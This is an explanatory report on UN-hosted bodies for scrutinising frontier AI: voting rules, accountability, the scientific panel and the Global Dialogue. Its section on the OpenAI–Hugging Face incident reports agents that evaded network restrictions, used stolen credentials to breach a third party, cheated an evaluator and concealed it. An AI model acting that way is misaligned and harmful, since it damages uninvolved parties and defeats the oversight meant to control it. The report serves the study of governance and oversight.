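# UN-hosted bodies for scrutinising frontier AI: membership, voting and review procedures

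## What a UN-hosted review body is and what its designers must decide

A UN-hosted review body is a panel, forum or agency that relies on the United Nations for its members, staff or premises. It gathers information about an actor's conduct, judges that conduct against a standard and reports its judgement. The UN has run such bodies since the 1940s, first for colonial territories and later for areas including human rights, nuclear material and air safety. In 2025 the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, added two bodies for artificial intelligence, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments. The rules a body's founders write strongly affect how much it can learn about the most capable AI systems and whether anyone has to answer for what it learns.

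### Frontier AI and who holds the evidence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and agents at a given time. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) pointed out in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the UN's university, that there is no agreed test for what counts as frontier AI. People often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in, but this works only while more computation keeps producing better models. If a review body's founding text set a fixed computing threshold, its reviewers could be examining the wrong models within a few years.

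Governments want outsiders to examine frontier AI systems partly because the systems could cause serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the first of the two new UN bodies, reported in July that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks and that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Governments also have to rely mostly on what developers tell them. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts see only the test data that developers choose to share. AI developers face no independent assessment as standardised as those for medicines and aircraft. They also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release widely, and no outsider checks those thresholds against a common measure.

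Some useful tests require more than typing questions into a model. One method examines a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, and an outside evaluator can use it on a closed model only if the company grants deeper access. Ordinary tests can also be unreliable, because models may recognise them and behave differently.

The United States and China host most of the companies that could grant such access. In 2025, by the panel's figures, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for 88%. Private firms produced 91% of the total. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", and concentration among frontier models is probably greater still. Most of the other 191 UN members, including many rich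 countries, lack the specialists to assess a frontier model even if they were given access to one.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the UN panel's report warns against developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about AI capabilities. The objection seems fair, though it is hard to see what else a panel without access of its own could have used.

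### What a body could examine

"Scrutiny of AI" can refer to three different jobs. One is examining the science, including what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, and how good the evidence is for a given risk. A body can do much of this work using published research, and no government or company has to defend itself.

A body might instead examine a state's oversight of its companies. Reviewers would ask whether the government requires safety tests, and whether its officials see the results and act on them. The state answers to the reviewers, who can learn a good deal from laws, budgets and interviews with regulators without access to a model.

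Examining a company or a model directly is much harder. To find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether a model will help someone build a weapon, reviewers need confidential records, staff who will talk, and often the model itself. In 2023, Hausenloy and Dennis wanted the UN to submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny and to strengthen forums where both developers and regulators account for themselves in public. They also thought the UN lacked the technical capacity to be a regulator and should concentrate on building norms. The UN still has that gap in expertise.

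A body can do one of these jobs well without helping with the others. For example, an excellent survey of the science may not show whether a given company kept a particular commitment.

### How a UN body comes to exist

The quickest way to create a review body is through a General Assembly resolution. Article 22 of the United Nations Charter allows the Assembly to set up whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary, and no parliament has to ratify the decision. The Assembly can fund the new body from a budget to which every member state must contribute. A state that falls two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote in the Assembly.

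Outside the UN's internal business, the General Assembly can only recommend. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but the Charter has no such clause for the Assembly. An Assembly resolution can therefore create a panel, fund it and invite people to talk to it, but it cannot compel a state to hand over information. It has even less power over a company, which is not a UN member and has no duties under the Charter.

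Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a shared programme for digital technology, at the Summit of the Future in 2024. Its commitments included creating a scientific panel on AI (Onmanorama, 2026). Governments annexed the Compact to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution, so it is one of the political commitments without legal force that *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) calls soft law.

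The Security Council could in principle order states to cooperate if it found a threat to international peace. But its substantive decisions need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. Neither is likely to vote for an unwanted inspection of its own companies.

A treaty can go further, because states that join it accept legal duties. They can commit to filing reports, admitting inspectors, and passing laws that require companies on their territory to keep records and disclose them. International law usually reaches private firms through national laws of this kind. But treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and they bind only the states that join. By the panel's figures, an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover about a tenth of the computing power in the largest clusters.

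States can also found a separate agency by treaty, with its own statute, members, staff and budget, and then link it to the UN by agreement. Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter set out this procedure for the "specialised agencies", which work in fields such as health and economic affairs. The Assembly may examine such an agency's administrative budget and make recommendations on it, but the agency's powers come from its own statute. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates are also separate organisations with treaty powers and agreements with the UN.

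A treaty, the UN Charter, gave the early Trusteeship Council legal powers that a General Assembly resolution alone could not have created. The Council supervised states that governed territories on the UN's behalf, and its seats were split equally between states that ran such territories and states that did not. It wrote a questionnaire on conditions in each territory, and the governing state had to submit an annual report based on it. The Council could also accept petitions and send visitors, but even under the treaty, visits took place "at times agreed upon" with the state under review.

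### Five design choices

Whichever route the founders take, they have to settle five matters, and the same five serve to compare one body with another.

Designers must first decide on *membership*. It is universal if every UN member, or every party to a treaty, may take part on equal terms, and selective if only some states or individuals sit. Universal membership makes it hard for a government to dismiss the body as belonging to other states, but it also puts the states under review among the reviewers. Individual members may serve in a personal capacity, speaking as experts and taking no instructions from a government or employer. This protects their independence less if governments choose them.

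Founders also choose a *decision rule*, which governs how the body adopts a finding, elects its members or changes its own procedures.

*Access to information* ranges from reading public material, through questionnaires and voluntary submissions, to entering premises and examining files. The level of access is closely related to the kind of reviewer. In peer review, states examine another state's conduct. In expert review, the reviewers are specialists who represent no state. In an inspection, reviewers visit sites or get direct access to materials and records under legal authority.

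*Publication* covers what the body must release and who may see, edit or block a text beforehand. A company will show more to a reviewer who promises to publish less, but if the reviewer publishes nothing, the public cannot tell a thorough review from one that went easy on the company.

*Follow-up* is what happens after the report: nothing, a debate, a deadline for a written reply, a second review to check on the first, or referral to someone with the power to punish.

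Designers must decide on membership, voting and review procedures together. For example, if every state is a member and all members must agree on findings, each state under review can veto the findings about itself.

### How the votes are counted

UN bodies mostly use four decision rules, and small differences between them matter a great deal. Here *Y* is the number of yes votes, *N* is the number of no votes and *M* is the total membership, which is 193 in the General Assembly. In an invented example, 90 states vote for a resolution asking states to open their AI companies to outside reviewers, 40 vote against it, 45 abstain and 18 stay away.

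| Rule | Condition for adoption | Result of the invented vote |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those present and voting | *Y* > *N* | 90 > 40, adopted |
| Two-thirds of those present and voting | *Y* ≥ ⅔(*Y* + *N*), or *Y* ≥ 2*N* | 90 ≥ 80, adopted |
| Majority of all members | *Y* > *M*/2, so at least 97 of 193 | 90 < 97, rejected |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails if even one of the 40 objects |

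The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* define members "present and voting" as those that vote yes or no, so abstentions are left out of the total. Where the rule is a majority of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no. That is why the same 90 votes win under the first two rules and lose under the third. The proposal only narrowly reaches two-thirds. If six of the 45 abstaining states had voted no, it would have needed 92 yes votes and failed, but it would still have passed easily by simple majority.

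A majority of the members must be present for the Assembly to decide anything, and 175 were present in the example. Taken literally, the rules would let a proposal pass with 97 states present, one voting yes and 96 abstaining. If a vote ties, the Assembly votes again within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the proposal.

The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include the budget, recommendations on peace and security, and elections to the UN's main councils. Other questions need a simple majority. Creating an AI review body is not on the list, so a simple majority should be enough, unless the Assembly first decides, also by simple majority, that the question is important. Approving the budget that pays for the body takes two-thirds. According to a 1977 United Nations legal opinion, the Assembly cannot change the Charter's majorities for its own decisions.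 A majority of all members is required mainly in elections, such as those for judges of the International Court of Justice.

UN lawyers understand consensus as adoption without a vote because no state formally objects, according to opinions that the UN's commission on trade law collected in a note on its own working methods (UNCITRAL, 2007). Consensus does not require everyone to agree, and states often let a text through while putting their reservations on record. In most UN bodies, an objection leads to a vote on the proposal. One state can block all the others only where consensus is the sole permitted method, so one of the opinions advised making it the preferred method but not the only one.

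The Arms Trade Treaty shows the difference between deciding by consensus and deciding by vote. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts how Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the treaty in March 2013 at a conference that had to adopt it by consensus. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which could vote, and within days it passed by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions.

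### What accountability consists of

A review body needs more than a fair vote and a good report to hold anyone accountable. Scholars of public administration often start from the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This gives four parts to look for in any review body: information, questioning, judgement and consequence.

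The word "accountability" is also used more loosely, for a quality that people praise in an organisation. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company may be admirably open without being answerable to anyone, so the mechanism is the sense that matters for judging institutions.

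Accountability requires an actor to be obliged to give information to a particular forum. A developer that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, which helps, but no forum has the job of examining the report, and the developer need not reply to anyone who does. Consultation does not count either, because a government that asks companies for their views on a future rule is gathering advice, while accountability concerns what somebody has already done.

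Scholars disagree about the fourth part. Some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens held that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information and can ignore the response. This disagreement matters for the UN because many of its bodies can question and criticise but very few can punish. Most of them would meet the looser definition.

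However, his own version is less demanding than it first appears. A consequence can be informal, such as damage to a reputation. He cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism and corruption. Somebody other than the forum may also impose the consequence. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but a parliament that reads their findings can press a minister, who can press the agency at fault. A UN body with no sanctions of its own could work the same way if a national regulator, a court or a large customer reads its findings and is willing to act on them.

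## The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026. The panel cannot punish anyone or require companies or governments to provide documents, but in September 2026 it published an assessment of how AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. This is probably the closest any UN body has come to reviewing a frontier developer's conduct.

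### What the resolution provides

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the panel's mandate. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and none may work for the UN. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so two employees of the same AI company may serve together. The current 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The United States and China, which dominate frontier AI, therefore together supply a tenth of the panel.

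Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing such interests after appointment. But the Assembly did not name anyone to check the disclosures, require anyone to publish them, or specify when a member with an interest must stay out of a discussion. It did require donors' contributions to be public.

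The panel's main product is one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Both must synthesise and analyse "existing research". This requirement is the main limit on the panel's ability to scrutinise companies, because it has to wait for somebody else, often the developer, to test a model and publish the result. Like any body created by an Assembly resolution, it cannot compel a company or state to cooperate. It may "consult informally with external experts", so it can talk to a company's engineers if they are willing.

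"Non-prescriptive" means that the panel can point out, for example, that no outsider verifies developers' safety thresholds, but cannot tell governments to change that. When the panel launched its first report on 1 July 2026, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and make it less able to supply evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said the restriction made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The distinction is unclear in practice, since in the same report the panel called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which most readers would take as a recommendation.

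The Assembly also excluded military matters from the panel's scope. The panel therefore left out autonomous weapons and any malicious use of chemical and biological technology that overlaps with the military domain. An army and a hospital can use the same frontier model, so the panel can assess only some of the model's uses.

The panel relies on UN staff paid from existing budgets and on voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, so an AI developer could donate. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact that starts in 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. If the panel angers enough governments, they could use that review to change or end its mandate.

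### How governments arrived at this design

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The opening text, or "zero draft", of 19 March 2025 gave the panel two committees, and the first revision had a committee appoint the members. The final version includes neither arrangement. Instead, the Secretary-General publishes an open call and recommends forty people, and the Assembly appoints them.

These changes followed from a disagreement about how much influence governments should have over the experts. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel. The result is closer to what the richer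 countries wanted. Developing countries got geographical balance, one of the two co-chairs and "due consideration" for government nominees. Governments can question the co-chairs at up to two meetings a year, but they don't review or approve the panel's drafts, whereas they do both for the UN climate panel's summaries.

Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and donor money and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Governments were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies, but the office still coordinates the secretariat, and its staff handle the panel's fundraising and communications. As a partial safeguard, three drafting staff from United Nations University answer to the panel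 on content.

Under the zero draft, the panel would have assessed AI "capabilities" as well as risks, "including by undertaking analysis" and identifying biases in models. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a narrower mandate, with text making clear that the panel does no new research and only gathers and distils what is already known. The final wording about "existing research" is close to that request, and the mandate no longer mentions capabilities or model biases, though others may also have wanted these changes. The changes removed the best textual argument for letting the panel run its own tests.

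The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which also proposed a council of 40 states, suggested that each working group publish a report every six months, with an update in between. The Assembly instead chose an annual report and optional briefs.

### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during the open call in autumn 2025, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Assembly as many names as there were seats.

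The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote, but the 117 in favour were still a majority of all UN members.

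The US representative called the panel and the yearly dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, though American officials may have been thinking about what it could lead to. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, and Mexico both regretted that a vote had been held.

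Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. It said the expert had close links to Russian state institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on the forty names as a single list, so it could not reject one person without rejecting everyone.

The American objection did not stop the appointments, and two Americans joined the panel. The objection may matter more later, because the panel depends on companies volunteering information. Most of the leading companies are American, and their government has in effect told them that the panel has no legitimate role in examining AI.

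### Working without written rules

According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for running the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the rest open. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides how experts prepare reports, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. The AI panel has no such plenary. According to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told members at the panel's first meeting in March that they would establish their own working methods. This helps the panel stay independent, because no government can use the rules to obstruct a finding. But members write the rules that bind them, and nobody outside the panel has to approve those rules.

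On the day the panel's members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

Bengio described the panel's working methods to the General Assembly on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The panel split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. They agreed unanimously that any member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Volunteers kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over its text. After a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel added a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. All members could sit in on its meetings too.

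These sound like sensible habits for forty strangers with a deadline. They leave three questions unanswered, and neither the FAQ nor the preliminary report's account of its process settles them:

- **Decisions.** The panel has described agreement by consensus, but has given no rule for what happens when members cannot agree.
- **Outside review.** Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might "potentially" set up a way to consult experts and others beyond its membership.
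- **Conflicts of interest.** Members must disclose their interests and must promise, as UN "experts on mission", not to take instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations for such experts also cover their conduct. The panel has not explained when a member must withdraw from work that touches an employer or funder.

### The preliminary report

According to the FAQ, the panel's first annual report was planned for July 2026. The panel instead issued a preliminary report and postponed the full version, which is due to go to the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The delay was reasonable given the time available. Members first met in March, held over 60 online meetings, and wrote the text in what Ressa called "about a month and a half".

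Most of the report reviews the science. The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and concluded that they rarely include any measurement of their real-world effect. It did not compare how well individual states supervise their companies. It complained about developers' private safety tests but could not investigate them. When asked at the launch what would fill the gaps in the evidence, Ressa called for independent evaluators to get access that protects users' privacy.

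Accounts differ on how much agreement a finding needed to be included in the report. Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on" and that everything in it had met that standard. Read literally, this gives each of the forty members a veto. The National understood the requirement to be a broad scientific consensus. The report's disclaimer also describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point, which allows a finding to stand even if some members reject it. The disclaimer calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where the drafters presumably meant "unanimous". The panel has not said how many objections would have been enough to remove a finding.

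The difference affects how to read the report. Ressa called its contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A government can learn from it what nearly all forty members accept, but not what thirty believe and ten dispute, which could be more useful to know when a risk is severe but uncertain. A near-unanimous threshold would also let any member soften a passage about an employer. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would not be visible in the published record.

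Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden made a related complaint a week after the launch. They called the result a "smoothed" consensus and wanted the panel to present competing scientific views and state its confidence in each. They said the panel's mandate explicitly covers disagreements as well as consensus, but that wording comes from the panel's own description of its mandate, not from the resolution. This hardly weakens the complaint, since the panel is falling short of a task it set itself.

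### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Ten days after the launch, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, had carried out the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems autonomously from beginning to end.

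While taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, the models gained access to the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the test answers, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel later said that problems had begun earlier inside OpenAI, where from May onwards agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, partly through an internal software tool not designed for the purpose, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported.

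Public knowledge of the incident depended largely on what OpenAI chose to release. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from within the industry in the first days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), it published 38 pages on 26 August after working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research. METR and Redwood, which both study AI risks, wrote a separate report. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explained that OpenAI had enlisted them and that they assessed only one part of the incident.

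The panel released its brief on 21 September, less than four weeks later. The UN climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. Working this quickly meant less editing and review. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get lighter scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

The web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists the panel's evidence as disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It mentions no interviews with OpenAI staff and no access to the agents' logs or the company's internal records. "Disclosures" could include material that a company handed over privately, but the panel does not claim to have received any, so it seems to have worked from published accounts. OpenAI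 decided what to release and which outsiders to let in, those outsiders examined part of the affair, and the panel interpreted what was published. If OpenAI had left out something important, the panel would have had little chance of noticing.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the agents had pursued a goal their developers never gave them, and that the incident exposed failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", according to passages from its brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly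 break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It added that halting this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or how soon one might happen.

The analysis is useful, particularly for governments without their own specialists. It is weaker as a review of OpenAI, because the panel had no agreed international standard for how a developer should contain a model under test. The panel made no recommendations, but described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that decision-makers might consider.

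OpenAI did not have to give the panel evidence or reply to the brief. In Bovens's terms, the panel had second-hand information and gave a judgement, but it could not make the company answer questions, and the only consequence it could impose was bad publicity. Guterres backed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage further, but this also depends on their goodwill.

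OpenAI's legal duties elsewhere were also patchy. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the affair probably falls outside the incident-reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, because the Act exempts pre-market testing. In the United States, Alabama opened an official investigation, according to *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the UN Security Council in the week the brief came out. Governments would at least hear from him there, but the appearance would not give the panel any right to OpenAI's files.

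### The dispute over independence

Much of the argument about the panel concerns its members' and donors' ties to the industry. By Oweke's count, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, names two members with industry jobs: Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. Members get no pay for their panel work, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN official's remarks to reporters, so most will need another income.

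There is a decent case for including such people, because much frontier research happens inside companies and a panel that cannot demand information especially needs members who know how developers work. The same UN official expected exchanges in both directions with private laboratories, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. But the panel has not shown how those safeguards work when it is examining a member's employer or a direct competitor.

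The September brief, for example, concerned a failure at OpenAI, one of Google DeepMind's main rivals. Barral spoke publicly as a panel member on the day of its release. When a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that both co-chairs made similar points at the same event, so there is no sign that she was promoting a company position. But the panel's announcements about the brief do not reveal whether she helped write it or stood aside.

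The Umeå group had raised the general problem in July. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. The panel gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate cash from in-kind support, and did not publish individual members' declarations of interest. The researchers said none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also suspected that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of its best-known members, and wanted the panel to explain how it picks topics.

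The researchers compared the AI panel with three older institutions. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' individual disclosure forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The researchers preferred the European Medicines Agency's approach. They and their publisher also disclosed their own connections. Virginia Dignum, one of the researchers, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the AI panel, and Tech Policy Press, which ran the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

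The dispute intensified four days after the brief, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, an article for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A shared donor does not show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. But outsiders cannot judge how much the ties matter while the amounts, conditions and members' declarations remain unpublished.

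The UN responds in its FAQ that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Most of this concerns independence from governments and the UN, which looks well protected. The safeguards against industry influence amount to private disclosure. Ressa was franker with the Assembly in June, conceding that the "pull" of governments and of a field that industry heavily funds does not disappear because forty experts sit around a table. She said the panel had "held the line".

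Tucker and colleagues proposed five remedies. The panel could adopt three on its own: publishing its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus; publishing summaries of its deliberations and its replies to expert feedback; and showing disagreements in its reports. They thought the other two were up to member states and the UN Secretariat. One is a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must withdraw, backed by full public declarations. The other is pooled funding that ties no donor to a particular report, together with a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. Governments could add both at the 2027 review, although a state that wants a weaker panel could also propose changes then.

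## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the panel. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days, open to every UN member and to companies, researchers and campaign groups. Unlike the panel, whose experts write findings, it produces none. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments can raise almost any civilian AI question there, but no state or company has to answer.

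### What the Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly described the dialogue as a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It listed seven subjects, from building computing capacity in poorer countries to open-source software. Two directly concern frontier AI: the safety of AI systems, and their transparency, accountability and human oversight. Like the panel, the dialogue may not address military AI.

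For each meeting, the Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, the only document the Assembly requires from each meeting. The UN's FAQ describes the dialogue as deliberately "not a negotiating forum". With no text to negotiate, every country can take part on an equal footing.

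A state or company can easily avoid answering questions by staying away, sending a junior official, or reading a prepared statement and ignoring what others ask. The co-chairs have no power to call witnesses or demand documents. Participants don't have to report beforehand on what they have done, and nobody is responsible for checking at one meeting whether they kept the promises they made at the last.

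The lack of a negotiated text has one advantage, which is that no government can veto a sentence in the co-chairs' summary. Two determined co-chairs could schedule a session on how developers contain the models they are testing, invite a particular company to explain itself, and record in the summary that it declined. Bovens would count the company's embarrassment as a mild consequence. But co-chairs are diplomats who need other governments' goodwill, so doing this would take unusual courage.

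### Two days in Geneva

According to the UN's FAQ, over 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said at the close that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 member states had registered. His figures come from *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the UN's automatic transcript of the last afternoon. The difference is probably people who registered but did not attend. On the lower count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, although *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes all of them as sitting at the same table.

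The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The US government had called the dialogue an overreach in February, so attending was a small concession. The European Union's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Russia's deputy digital minister complained that model developers, cloud providers and chip makers sometimes restrict access to frontier technology, and offered to share Russia's experience of building its own models.

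In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers partly followed this advice by holding breakout discussions on four themes, each led jointly by a government and a non-governmental co-chair. But with so many governments attending, statements inevitably still took up a lot of the time. If 163 delegations each speak for three minutes, they need just over eight hours. On the last afternoon the co-chairs were still working through the previous day's list of speakers. The meeting overran, and López said she hoped there would be more time to hear everyone.

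The UN's outline of the programme includes no session for questioning frontier companies. On the last afternoon, a moderator asked a panellist who works with AI companies what makes governance credible to innovators. The panellist wanted rules that keep pace with the technology, with standard methods for evaluating models but more flexibility over how each industry uses them. Nobody in this exchange had to account for past conduct. A delegate may have pressed a developer harder in one of the breakout rooms, but the developer would have been free to ignore the question.

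Senior people from the frontier companies met governments elsewhere that summer. In June, G7 leaders had a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Tanner and colleagues. On 8 July, the day after the dialogue closed, the UN's telecommunications agency held the first meeting of its AI for Good Global Commission, also in Geneva. The commission's roughly 44 members include heads of state, the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon, and senior figures from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It made the 2.2 billion people without internet access its priority. Companies seem willing to join UN bodies as partners, a much more comfortable role than being reviewed by them.

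OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within a week of the dialogue's close. The panel published its brief on the incident about ten weeks later, but the dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. Because it meets for only two days a year, the dialogue can hardly respond to events in frontier AI unless they happen shortly before a meeting.

### What the co-chairs reported

The co-chairs' summary seems to have been slow to appear, judging by the title of CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed:

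- AI could do much for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build real capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
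- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

Governments are unlikely to object to much in the four points, which don't name any state or company and set no standard for judging a developer's conduct. The points aren't binding either, since the UN calls them the co-chairs' own observations and "not a negotiated outcome document".

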